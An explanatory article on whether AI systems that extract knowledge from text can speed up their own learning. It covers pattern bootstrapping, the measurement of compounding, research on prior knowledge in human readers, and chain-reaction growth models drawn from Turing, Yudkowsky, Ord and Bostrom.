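# Bootstrapped knowledge acquisition: can a system learn enough by reading to speed up its own learning?

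## What would it mean for reading to speed up later learning?

In bootstrapped knowledge acquisition, an artificial intelligence program gathers knowledge from written text and uses it to gather more. Researchers first give the program a small stock of facts or examples. The program searches documents for more facts, adds them to its store, and searches the documents again using the larger store. Researchers hope that knowing more will make the program better at reading, so that each pass through the documents yields more than the last. It is hard to tell whether a system has managed this, because its store of facts can grow for years without its reading getting any better.

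### The cost of entering knowledge by hand

Interest in the method grew out of a problem with expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's judgement by applying rules taken from that specialist. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one called PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. Its diagnostic knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. Engineers got the rules from a lung physiologist by working through 100 patient cases, then ran the program on more cases and fixed the gaps and contradictions they found. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required.

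All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, which Feigenbaum presented as surprisingly quick. But that is only about one rule an hour, which would be far too slow for a program that needs to know about the world rather than one kind of lung test. A million rules would take roughly 450 working years of experts' time, not counting the engineers'. Feigenbaum's group had already concluded, from earlier work on a chemistry program, that acquiring knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building such systems. The field came to call it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Cyc, a store of general knowledge that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was an attempt to overcome it largely through human labour. The University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) gives the original estimate as 350 person-years and the total by June 2017 as about 1,000 person-years and $120 million, for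 21 million axioms and rules.

Text looked like an alternative to having experts enter knowledge by hand, because people had already written so much down. Nirenburg and Oates, in the *Preface* to a symposium on the subject, observed that text holds the majority of human knowledge and that much of it is on the web, where machines can access it. A program that could read might acquire in a moment a fact that had taken an hour of an expert's time. Something like this did happen for simple facts about people, places and things. Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine Knowledge*, a survey of the field, that public collections hold millions of such entities and billions of statements about them. They credit automatic harvesting from web pages and text with going beyond what hand-built collections could reach.

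PUFF also shows that reading relieves the bottleneck only for knowledge that somebody has written down. No medical textbook of the time recorded its 55 rules, so a program could not have learned them from books. Feigenbaum thought that much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert cannot state it unprompted, and engineers had to draw it out case by case.

### One sentence through the loop

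Weikum and colleagues explain the method with a toy example that begins, "Singers like Elvis Presley were kings of rock'n'roll." A program that reads this sentence needs a knowledge base, a store of statements that it can look up and reason with, to hold what it finds. It also needs an ontology, the list of categories and relations that the knowledge base can express. Suppose the ontology has a category *singer*, filed under the broader category *musician*, but nothing for being a king of a musical genre. Then the program can turn only the first half of the sentence into a statement, however well it handles the grammar.

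At first, the only statement about singers in the knowledge base is that Elvis Presley is one, which a person entered. Knowledge or examples that people supply before a system starts to learn by itself are called its seed. One example is enough for a toy system, but for real systems Weikum and colleagues mention 10 to 100 for each property the program is to learn.

The program finds a sentence containing Presley's name in its documents and replaces the name with a blank, which leaves the phrase "singers like X". If the phrase occurs often enough around the names of known singers, the program keeps it as a pattern. The extractor, the part of the system that turns text into statements, then has another way to identify singers.

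In other documents, the pattern matches "Singers like Nina Simone fused jazz, soul and gospel", so the extractor proposes that Nina Simone is a singer. This is now a belief, a statement that the system holds with some degree of confidence, whether or not it is true. If the confidence is high enough, the program adds the statement to the knowledge base and treats it just like the seed. The program then searches for Simone's name and finds "Nina Simone's vocal performance was amazing", which gives it a second pattern, "X's vocal performance". With this pattern, the extractor can catch sentences that it would have missed before. Bootstrapping means using what a system has already learned as training material for its next round of learning. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a Carnegie Mellon project, ran a variant of this procedure at large scale and found hundreds of patterns for musicians,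 including "ballads reminiscent of X".

The toy example goes on for three rounds:

| Round | Pattern learned | Names added as singers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | singers like X | Nina Simone |
| 2 | X's vocal performance | Amy Winehouse, Queen |
| 3 | voice of X | Françoise Hardy, Donald Trump |

Queen is an error because it is a band, and Trump was wrongly extracted from a sentence about his great voice growing loud and angry. Precision, the share of extracted statements that are correct, falls from one out of one after the first round to two out of three after the second and three out of five after the third. Weikum and colleagues made up the example to illustrate the problem, so these fractions are not measurements, but they say that in general the basic procedure keeps finding more true statements as it runs while its precision falls.

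The main protection for such a shallow reader is redundancy, the repetition of one fact in many documents. Web pages call Presley a singer in dozens of different wordings, while the evidence that Trump is one comes down to a few odd sentences. Weikum and colleagues turn this into arithmetic. A pattern's confidence is the number of times it occurs with known singers, divided by the number of times it occurs with known singers or known non-singers. A name's confidence follows from the patterns around it:

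confidence of a name = (for each trusted pattern, the name's occurrences with it × the pattern's confidence, all added up) ÷ (the name's occurrences with any pattern at all)

Suppose a name occurs ten times, six of them in "singers like X", a pattern with a confidence of 0.9, two in "X's vocal performance", with a confidence of 0.6, and two in phrases unrelated to singing. The name's confidence is (5.4 + 1.2) ÷ 10, or 0.66. A politician whose name occurs a thousand times, five of them after "voice of", scores close to zero. Weikum and colleagues also count how many different trusted patterns a name occurs with, so that a single bad pattern isn't enough to get a name accepted. A fact that only one document states lacks this support, so the program must either read the sentence properly or risk an error.

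### Gaining facts and gaining skill

The loop produces two kinds of knowledge: facts about the world, such as that Nina Simone is a singer, and reading skills, such as the pattern "X's vocal performance", which is useful only for finding more facts. Nirenburg and Oates call acquiring the first kind "learning by reading", which is the automatic extraction of knowledge from text in a form that a machine can use. They call acquiring the second kind "learning to read", which is the automatic growth of the resources that extraction depends on, such as ontologies and lexicons (dictionaries written for programs). They see a "clear symbiotic relationship" between the two, because larger resources let a system extract better over time and better extraction enlarges the resources. In the toy example, Simone's entry produced the second pattern, which then produced Amy Winehouse's entry.

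Facts can also help a reader directly, without any new pattern. In *Machine Reading as a Process of Partial Question-Answering*, Clark and Harrison (2010) used a hand-built knowledge base of about 2,000 axioms on cell biology. Their program read the phrase "the mitotic spindle, consisting of microtubules", in which "consisting of" could mean several things. It treated the phrase as a question, whether the spindle consists of microtubules, and searched the knowledge base for any relation between the two. It found that microtubules are a part of the spindle and took that as the meaning. The program treated anything it could not confirm this way as a candidate for a new fact.

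However, the program could use its knowledge base to settle the meaning of a statement only if the knowledge base already contained that statement. For new statements, it relied on about 100 hand-written rules and general statistics about word senses, and it used known facts mainly as places to attach new ones. Clark and Harrison assumed that most of what the program read would be familiar to it, and they claimed only that the method might be useful for suggesting additions to a human engineer. A system built this way could become very good at recognising facts it already knows while hardly improving at learning new ones. The symbiosis that Nirenburg and Oates call clear is therefore a hypothesis about how knowing more facts makes a system better at learning, and it could be true of some designs but not others.

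### Three claims and the measurements that would show them

Researchers were slow to agree on how to measure any of this. In 2010, the organisers of the *First International Workshop on Formalisms and Methodology for Learning by Reading* still listed the choice of evaluation metrics as an open question. Measurement is difficult partly because "the system is learning" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

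**Accumulation** means that the amount of correct knowledge grows. To show it, people check a random sample of the knowledge base at two dates and, for each date, multiply the total number of statements by the precision of the sample. The check is needed because a knowledge base can grow from 1 million statements at 90 percent precision to 1.5 million at 60 percent and still contain only 900,000 correct statements.

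**Improvement** means that the system reads the same kind of text more accurately than it used to. To measure this, people annotate a fixed set of documents that the system has never seen, run early and late versions of the system on them, and compare the versions' precision and recall (the share of the facts in the text that the system finds). The documents have to stay the same, or at least equally hard, because switching from essays to tidy lists would raise the scores even if the system hadn't improved.

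**Compounding** means that knowledge gained by reading raises the rate at which the system gains more, without added help from people. Testing for it requires a controlled experiment with two copies of the same software, one that keeps everything the system has learned from reading and one reset to its seed. Both copies read the same new documents without human help, and the experimenter counts the correct facts each gains per thousand documents, excluding any that either copy had at the start. If the fuller copy gains more, its knowledge is the reason. Repeating the experiment with progressively larger stores of knowledge would show whether the advantage grows or fades.

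Without the second copy, comparing this year's rate of learning with last year's can mislead. The rate may rise for reasons unrelated to what the system knows. It may also fall even though the knowledge is helping, because the system learned the easy facts first and the remaining ones are rare or awkwardly phrased.

A rising count of facts, even an audited one, is evidence only of accumulation. If an extractor that never changes finds 1,000 new statements a day at 80 percent precision, it adds 800 correct ones daily and 292,000 in a year. Yet it reads as well on the last day as it did on the first, and nothing it stored has affected what it found next. Improvement doesn't guarantee compounding either. Engineers may have caused it, or the gain in accuracy may be mostly on statements the system already holds, as it could be in Clark and Harrison's design.

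Even a curve that bends upward may do so because of something outside the loop, most obviously new software. Weikum and colleagues point out that the pattern "X's great voice" misses singers whose voice is described as haunting, and that allowing any adjective would catch them. The yield would jump as soon as engineers made that change. Running the new software with the old knowledge base would show how much of the jump came from the software.

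Human corrections are harder to spot, because a few minutes of typing can make the program's reading more accurate for months. Suppose somebody tells the program that the Beatles and Barack Obama are not singers. The program lowers its confidence in every pattern that occurs with those names, including patterns that would have led it to label Queen and Trump as singers, and it keeps avoiding such mistakes for as long as it runs. On a chart, the improvement looks as if the program were teaching itself.

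Adding text can make all three claims appear true at once. An extractor of fixed skill will find up to twice as many statements in twice as many pages, so a document collection that grows faster every year produces a knowledge base that does the same. The extra pages also repeat facts the system has already processed, which makes it easier to sort true beliefs from false ones. Precision can therefore rise too, even though the system reads each sentence no better than before.

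## Why would knowing more help a system learn from text?

The hope that reading makes later reading easier depends on three assumptions: writers leave out what they expect readers to know, readers need that knowledge to work out what a text means, and reading is a good way to acquire it. If all three are true, each document a system reads should make the next one easier, and the system should learn faster over time. There is good evidence for the first two. The third is much less clear, because writers may leave the same things out of every document.

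### The box in the pen

The standard example comes from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's attack on machine translation, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his story, a boy called John looks for his toy box and is very happy to find it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. English speakers choose the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

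People can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know roughly how big these things are. A toy box fits easily inside a playpen but is far too large for a writing pen. None of this is in the story, because nobody writing about John would think to mention it.

Bar-Hillel was replying partly to Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for readers who already understand the world. A program could store John's whole story and still find nothing in it about the size of playpens. Associations between words don't solve the problem either. A program that takes "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong,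 although the two sentences contain the same words.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could just give the machine the knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts. For example, anyone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. They infer these facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same. He was too pessimistic about what programs could do, since present-day language models interpret sentences like his without difficulty. But he was right that the sentence is hard because the story alone doesn't contain enough information to settle what "pen" means.

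He also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and he was willing to believe that some scientific articles contain none. For his purposes it was enough that they occur sometimes. A translation program has to translate every sentence, so one that occasionally fails needs a human editor. A program that reads to collect facts has an easier job, because it can often skip a sentence it doesn't understand and get the same fact from a plainer one.

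In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) thought that readers need background knowledge almost constantly. They took the first article they saw that day, the lead story in the *Wall Street Journal*, as an example. In two sentences, Texaco "lost" a ruling in a "battle", the Supreme Court "dismantled" its protection against a "crippling" payment, and the company ended up on the "brink" of bankruptcy. A program that knows only the literal meanings of these words could not understand the story. Two sentences are a tiny sample, though, and Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that dictionaries handle many common metaphors by listing them as extra meanings.

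Without background knowledge, a reader can also understand every word of a text and miss what it implies. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat described an encyclopedia passage which said that Napoleon died on St Helena and that the news greatly saddened Wellington. A person reading it can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon. To infer this, a program needs the knowledge that people live for one unbroken stretch of time and must be alive to be sad. Without that knowledge, it could extract both statements correctly but couldn't infer which man died first.

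### Learning at the fringe

Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, asked why learning programs don't keep learning until they become generally intelligent. He answered that "most of our learning occurs at the fringe of what we already know". We learn a new thing by connecting it to something familiar, so the more a person knows, the more they can connect new knowledge to. If that is right, learning should speed up as knowledge grows, and a program that starts with almost nothing should learn slowly.

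Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, had already suggested how the process might work. Following the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, they said that people usually take in something new by finding the most similar thing they know and noting the differences. People adding concepts to Cyc could do the same by hand. To add patients to a knowledge base that already covered students, someone could copy the entry for students, which described them as people who received a service, and add only that the service was medical care and that something was wrong with the typical patient's health. As the knowledge base grew, it would be more likely to contain an entry close enough to copy.

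Lenat's talk includes a measurement of how much time existing knowledge could save. His team spent about four hours diagramming a group of medical specialties, then about nine minutes on the educational professions, which they produced by copying the medical entries and replacing patients with students. The second task was about 27 times faster. But this was a single trial on two similar subjects, and people decided which entries matched. It shows that existing knowledge can speed up data entry, but not that it speeds up reading.

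Lenat and Feigenbaum cited two of Lenat's earlier programs as evidence of what happens without a large stock of knowledge. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time on problems in half a dozen fields. Both programs surprised Lenat with what they found, but neither kept learning. Lenat and Feigenbaum blamed the small amount of knowledge the programs had started with. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after the fact, and they reported no experiment in which they gave either program more knowledge to see whether it would keep learning.

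Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched how fast a system would gain knowledge by different methods as it knew more. Entering knowledge by hand would go at a roughly constant rate. Learning from language would be ineffective at first but would overtake manual entry once the system knew enough. Learning by discovery would speed up too, but for a long time it would be slower than being told things. So they proposed to build a large knowledge base by hand, let the system read until it reached the limits of what people know, and then have it do its own research. Lenat called the point at which learning from text becomes more efficient than manual entry the crossover, and in 1989 he expected Cyc to reach it in 1994. The sketch was not based on measurements, and Lenat and Feigenbaum said that only building the system would settle several of its details.

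Some of their other claims suggest that the speed-up would fade. They held that, on any difficult task, each added piece of knowledge is worth more than the last only until the system reaches ordinary competence. Beyond that point, extra knowledge mostly helps with rare cases. They also said that learning is a task like any other. If both claims are true, reading should get easier quickly while a system is picking up what most writers assume readers know, then more slowly once it knows most of it. They estimated that people share about a million concepts, and guessed that a system would need 20 to 50 percent of them.

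### Knowledge that writers never state

It is doubtful whether a system could learn this shared knowledge by reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum, who called it "consensus reality", said that people rarely pass it on explicitly. Their examples include that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. If an encyclopedia says that a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the reader is supposed to realise that the coke and ore are worth less than the metal, since otherwise nobody would bother. A writer who spelled this out would confuse or insult the reader. Lenat's team was going through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and entering such assumptions by hand, because it considered them much more important than the stated facts.

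This is a serious problem for the idea that reading makes further reading easier. If one writer leaves out a fact because everybody knows it, other writers will leave it out for the same reason, and reading more documents won't help. A program might read a thousand articles about the Napoleonic Wars and learn dates, battles and the names of generals. If none of the articles mentions that dead people cannot be sad, the program will have more facts but be no better than before at working out that Wellington outlived Napoleon.

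Lenat and Feigenbaum's way round this was to have people supply the common sense before the system started reading. But then reading has to provide some other kind of knowledge that makes later reading easier, most likely specialist knowledge. For example, a biology textbook might explain what a habitat is in its first chapter and use the word without explanation from then on. A program that learned the definition could understand the rest of the book more easily. Along these lines, Lenat proposed in 1989 to give the finished system a carefully graded series of readings, ask it thought-provoking questions and help it over difficult parts with metaphors drawn from what it already knew. But a system taught this way might owe much of its progress to its teachers, and that part wouldn't count as compounding.

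Text may also contain indirect evidence for facts that nobody states. Hundreds of stories might mention toddlers sitting in a playpen surrounded by toys, without any of them giving the playpen's size. A program that combined these stories could work out that a playpen is bigger than a toy box. Language models seem to pick up a good deal of common sense this way, since their training data is largely text. But an extractor that works one sentence at a time would miss these facts, because no single sentence contains them. How well a system can learn unstated knowledge therefore depends on its design as well as on what writers leave out, which later researchers tried to measure.

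### What happens when people read

The argument gets much of its appeal from human readers, who seem to learn more easily about subjects they already know. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tested whether prior knowledge of a topic counts for more than general reading ability. They tested 624 pupils at an American middle school on their knowledge of baseball and selected 64. Half were good readers and half were poor readers, and within each group half knew a lot about baseball and half knew little. Pupils counted as high on either measure if they scored above the 70th percentile, and as low if they scored below the 30th.

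Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, divided into five parts. After each part, the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it aloud. Recht and Leslie had broken the text down into 197 propositions, each containing a single idea, and they counted how many each pupil included in the retelling. The averages were as follows:

| | Knew a lot about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
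|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Pupils who knew about baseball remembered about 64 more propositions than pupils who didn't, while good readers remembered about 19 more than poor readers. Poor readers who knew the game remembered far more than good readers who didn't. Recht and Leslie concluded that good readers had no advantage over poor readers with the same knowledge, because the difference across all their measures was not statistically significant. That conclusion seems too strong, because good readers did better both among pupils who knew baseball and among those who didn't, and with only 16 pupils in each group the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Some context on context* (2020), a blog post about this research, also warns that the study was small and that people often rely on simplified second-hand accounts of it.

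The results show that knowledge can make a text much easier to take in. They don't show that it speeds up learning over time, because the pupils had learned about baseball before the experiment and read only one passage about it. To test that, the researchers would have had to check whether knowledge gained from that passage helped with the next one. Even the pupils who knew little about baseball understood running, throwing and wanting to win, unlike a program starting from a small seed.

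A larger study suggests that a little knowledge may not help much. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, tested 3,534 high school students on what they knew about ecology and then on how well they understood texts about it. The students, who came from 37 schools, picked out which of 44 words had to do with ecosystems and answered multiple-choice questions about the subject. They then read the texts and answered 34 comprehension questions (Association for Psychological Science, *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*).

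The researchers fitted two straight lines to the results, one for students with low knowledge scores and one for students with high scores, and let the data determine where the lines met. They met at about 59 percent correct on the knowledge test. The slope relating knowledge to comprehension was 0.18 below that threshold and 0.81 above it. Recognising basic words such as "habitat" and "species" better predicted which side of the threshold a student was on than recognising rarer ones such as "bioremediation".

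This fits Lenat's idea that a learner needs to know a good deal before knowing more helps. If the same is true of programs, one that starts with little knowledge could read for a long time without reading becoming any easier. But the study covered only one topic, and it cannot show that more knowledge caused better comprehension, because the researchers did not change what anyone knew. The threshold may also come partly from the test. A student who guesses on all 44 words will get about 22 right, so differences among low scores may be largely luck, which would make the first line flatter than it should be.

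In 1986, the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that success in reading builds on itself. He called this pattern "Matthew effects", after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Children who read well tend to read more, which expands their vocabulary and makes them better readers still, while children who struggle tend to avoid reading and fall further behind. But good readers could pull ahead just by reading more pages, even if they learned no more from each page than anyone else. That part of the effect doesn't apply to a program, because its operators decide how much it reads.

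### Final scores and gains

A learner who knows more at the end hasn't necessarily learned more along the way. Suppose two students take a 100-point test before and after a course. One goes from 20 to 40 and the other from 60 to 70. The student who started with more knowledge also finished with more, so prior knowledge predicts the final score. But this student gained only 10 points, compared with the other's 20. Because students who start near the top have less room to improve, researchers can divide the points gained by the points that were still available. Each student then has a gain of 25 percent (20 out of 80 and 10 out of 40), so prior knowledge doesn't predict this measure.

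*Domain-Specific Prior Knowledge and Learning* (Simonsmeier et al., 2021) is a meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes, which are results from earlier studies converted to a common scale. It separates how much people know after learning from how much they gain. Knowledge before learning had a correlation of 0.534 with knowledge afterwards, so people who started ahead tended to finish ahead. Its correlation with gains, adjusted for the room left to improve, was −0.059, which is close to zero. Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, notes that researchers had long known how well prior knowledge explains learning outcomes, and that the new finding came from separating outcomes from gains.

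The average correlation between prior knowledge and learning gains is near zero, but Simonsmeier and colleagues estimated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.688 and 0.621. In some settings, then, people who know more learn much more, and in others they learn much less. Even adjusted gains can be hard to compare, because a student who already has most of the answers may have only the hardest ones left, and might need a lot of knowledge just to match a beginner's rate of improvement. Still, these results undermine the most common evidence for the argument, which is that knowledgeable people go on to do well. A system that starts the year with the largest knowledge base may likewise finish with the largest simply because of its head start.

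A better test is to teach some people the background knowledge and see whether they then learn faster. In *Retrieval-Based Learning and Prior Knowledge*, Buchin and Mulligan describe an experiment that randomly assigned people to train for three days on several topics in one of two academic subjects. Everyone then studied new passages from both subjects. *The prior knowledge paradox*, an essay that discusses an experiment with a similar design, reports that people found a new topic in the subject they had trained in less effortful but learned it no better. A comparison much like this one would show whether learning compounds in a machine. Three days of training may be too little, however, and the Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) cautions that knowledge acquired in an experiment differs from what students build up over years.

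Prior knowledge can make reading worse if it is wrong. *Learning New Information from Text* compares what average and poor readers learned when their existing beliefs were correct, mistaken, or absent. Both groups were better at learning something new than at correcting a mistaken belief. When a text contradicted what they believed, they tended to answer later questions from their old belief rather than from the text. Similarly, if a program uses its stored beliefs to interpret new sentences, its earlier extraction errors could cause it to misread more as it reads more.

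## When would growing knowledge become a chain reaction?

Knowledge can make reading easier without keeping the learning going. Suppose ten new facts help a system learn five more. Those five will lead to two or three, and the process soon stops. If ten new facts lead to eleven, learning can continue for as long as there is text to learn from. People usually describe this difference in terms from nuclear physics.

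### Atomic piles and ideas

Alan Turing (1950) made the comparison in the paper that introduced his test of machine intelligence. He was answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it. On this view, a machine responds to an idea and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing suggested comparing the machine to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, instead.

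When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the reactor. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one.

A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons, so there is a critical size above which the reaction keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few people, one idea may lead to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could work that way but didn't claim to have shown that it could. He called these passages "recitations tending to produce belief".

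Turing's own plan didn't need a chain reaction. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that pace about sixty people would need fifty years to write the program he had in mind. He proposed instead to build a simple "child" program and educate it, and he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, made the comparison more exact by using physicists' neutron multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. His example is the pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at only 1.0006, the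 level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

The reaction was slow enough to control because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without these late neutrons, a k of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on both k and how long each round takes. A savings account that pays 2 percent a year grows more slowly than the reaction in Fermi's pile, despite having a larger multiplication factor, because each of its rounds lasts a year.

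Yudkowsky was writing about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to design better AIs could set off a rapid series of improvements. He described a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an "explosion" with k far above 1 and very short rounds. He added that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. The physics illustrates the arithmetic but provides no evidence about what k would be for a mind or a machine.

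### Facts that lead to other facts

For a reading system, k is the average number of new correct facts that the system can learn as a result of learning one fact. In the toy example about singers, the seed was Elvis Presley, and each of the three rounds added one correct name, so k was 1. If we also counted the incorrect names, Queen and Donald Trump, the process would seem to be speeding up.

If a system starts with a seed of S facts, the first round of reading adds S × k facts, the second adds S × k × k, and so on. When k is below 1, the additions shrink and the total, including the seed, approaches a limit:

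total facts = S ÷ (1 − k)

A seed of 1,000 facts therefore grows to 2,000 if k is 0.5 and to 10,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, there is no limit until the text runs out:

| k | Facts added in round 10 | Total after round 10 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 349 | 6,862 | 10,000 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 11,000 | all the facts in the text |
| 1.1 | 2,594 | 18,531 | all the facts in the text |

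It would be hard to tell early on which kind of system this was. After one round, the total is 1,900 if k is 0.9 and 2,100 if k is 1.1, and in both cases it keeps rising for a long time. The way to tell is to check whether the amount added each round is shrinking, as it does when k is 0.9, or growing, as it does when k is 1.1.

When k is just below 1, small changes in k have a large effect on the final total. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total from 10,000 to 100,000. A slightly better extractor might therefore let the system learn far more, even though the system still couldn't sustain its own learning.

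A system with k below 1 can also look self-sustaining if people keep adding facts. Suppose k is 0.9 and people enter 100 facts by hand in every round. The system will settle at 1,000 new facts per round, 900 of which come from its own reading. Fermi's pile levelled off in a similar way before the final pull of the rod. If people stop entering facts, the number of new facts will fall by a tenth each round until it is close to zero. The system would still be well worth having, since each fact entered by hand eventually yields nine more. Reading could become cheaper than manual entry, which is Lenat's crossover, while k was still well below 1.

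When k is above 1, whether anybody notices the chain reaction depends on how long each round takes. If k stayed at 1.1 and the documents contained 10 million facts, the system would need 72 rounds to learn them all. That would take about ten weeks at one round a day, but six years at one round a month.

### Knowledge that goes on helping

This model assumes that each fact helps only for a limited time. That is reasonable for a fixed collection of documents, because once a program has processed every sentence that mentions Presley, it can gain little more from knowing that he is a singer. But if new documents keep arriving, the same fact can help repeatedly. In Fermi's pile, the neutrons multiplied and the uranium determined k. In a knowledge base, facts may both multiply and help determine k, because a larger store can help the system learn more from each new fact.

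A different equation fits this case better:

dK/dt = cKᵃ

K is the number of facts the system knows, and dK/dt is the number it gains per unit of time. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent a describes how strongly the pace depends on what the system already knows. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the same equation as a model of AI systems that improve AI.

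If a is 0, knowledge makes no difference and the system learns at a constant rate. If a is negative, learning slows down as knowledge grows. Suppose a system knows 1 million facts and is gaining 100,000 a year. The table gives the number of years it would need for each doubling of its knowledge:

| a | 1 to 2 million | 2 to 4 million | 4 to 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
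| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

When a is 0.5, learning compounds. The system gains facts twice as fast when it has 4 million facts as it did when it had 1 million, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When a is 1, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. The doublings get faster only when a is above 1. A researcher could therefore find compounding in a system whose learning will never become a chain reaction.

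The effect could also be too weak to notice. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making search 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so Google's next improvement will arrive only about 0.05 percent sooner.

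When a is above 1, the equation produces an infinite amount of knowledge by a definite date, which is 20 years away in the last row of the table. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and he gives a reason why a real feedback loop might not even head towards it. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, even a few seconds, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of knowledge. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but reaching infinity would require the trips to keep getting shorter without limit. A program that has to go through a collection of documents on every trip can't do that, and it would run out of documents anyway.

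### Why k should fall

A system usually learns the easy facts first, so as it learns more, each new fact is less likely to lead to another that it can learn and doesn't already know. Ord describes a similar "fishing-out" effect in economic models of research, in which each new idea makes the next one harder to find.

When AI systems do the research in those models, improving their efficiency provides more research labour, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. Ord writes the exponent as 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra labour raises output and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, the exponent is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. Similarly, a reading system gains from knowing more but loses as the easy facts run out.

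In the more pessimistic argument behind Yudkowsky's fizzle, steady improvements on most interesting problems take exponentially more computing work, so the return on an amount of work w grows only like log(w). With logarithms to base 2, 1,000 units of work bring a return of about 10. Putting those 10 back in as extra work raises the return by only about 0.01, and the next reinvestment adds far less.

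Depletion alone can stop a chain reaction well before a system has learned everything in its documents. Suppose the documents contain a million facts, the system starts with 1,000 of them, and k would be 1.5 if every fact were still unlearned but falls in proportion to the share that remains. At first, each round is nearly one and a half times as large as the last. By the thirteenth round, which adds about 72,000 facts, the system knows about a third of the facts and k has dropped to 1. After that the rounds shrink, and learning stops with about 380,000 facts still unlearned. Extraction errors would stop it sooner if they led to further errors.

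The system could become a much better reader during the same period and still learn less from each batch of documents. Suppose an early batch contains 5,000 facts it doesn't know, and it learns 20 percent of them, or 1,000. A similar batch later contains only 1,000 facts it doesn't know. These are harder, but it can now learn 40 percent of them. That gives it 400 new facts, 60 percent fewer than it learned from the early batch.

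### One large jump

A system could also learn a great deal very quickly without any chain reaction. Bostrom's model, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises, divides the effort put into making a system more intelligent by the difficulty of doing so. He calls this difficulty "recalcitrance" and thinks it could be very low for a system that can improve just by acquiring knowledge. He imagines a program that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a machine. Within a few weeks, it might master everything in the Library of Congress. He calls this stock of ready-made material a "content overhang" because it has built up before any machine can use it.

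Suppose a library contains 100 million facts and a program can learn 5 million of them. Engineers then improve the software so that it can learn 60 million. The program reads the library again and gains 55 million facts in a week. A graph of its knowledge would look like an explosion, yet k could be zero, because the new facts may not have helped it learn any others.

A jump and a chain reaction could also happen together. A system that learned basic vocabulary by reading might cross a threshold like the one O'Reilly and colleagues found among students, and then be able to understand many books for the first time. The few facts that took it over the threshold would have a very large effect. But it could cross that threshold only once, and what it learned from the books might do little to help it learn more.

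A participant in the reading group doubted that much unread text would be left for such a jump. A program would presumably get better at reading by reading, so it would have gone through most of the internet by the time it reached human level. Another participant replied that less capable programs might be unable to read at all, and might acquire the ability suddenly. That is possible, but the same participant conceded that the suddenness would need explaining. The history of language models supports the original doubt, since they became good readers by training on vast amounts of text. They could still get better at using what they had read, but no large body of unread text remained.

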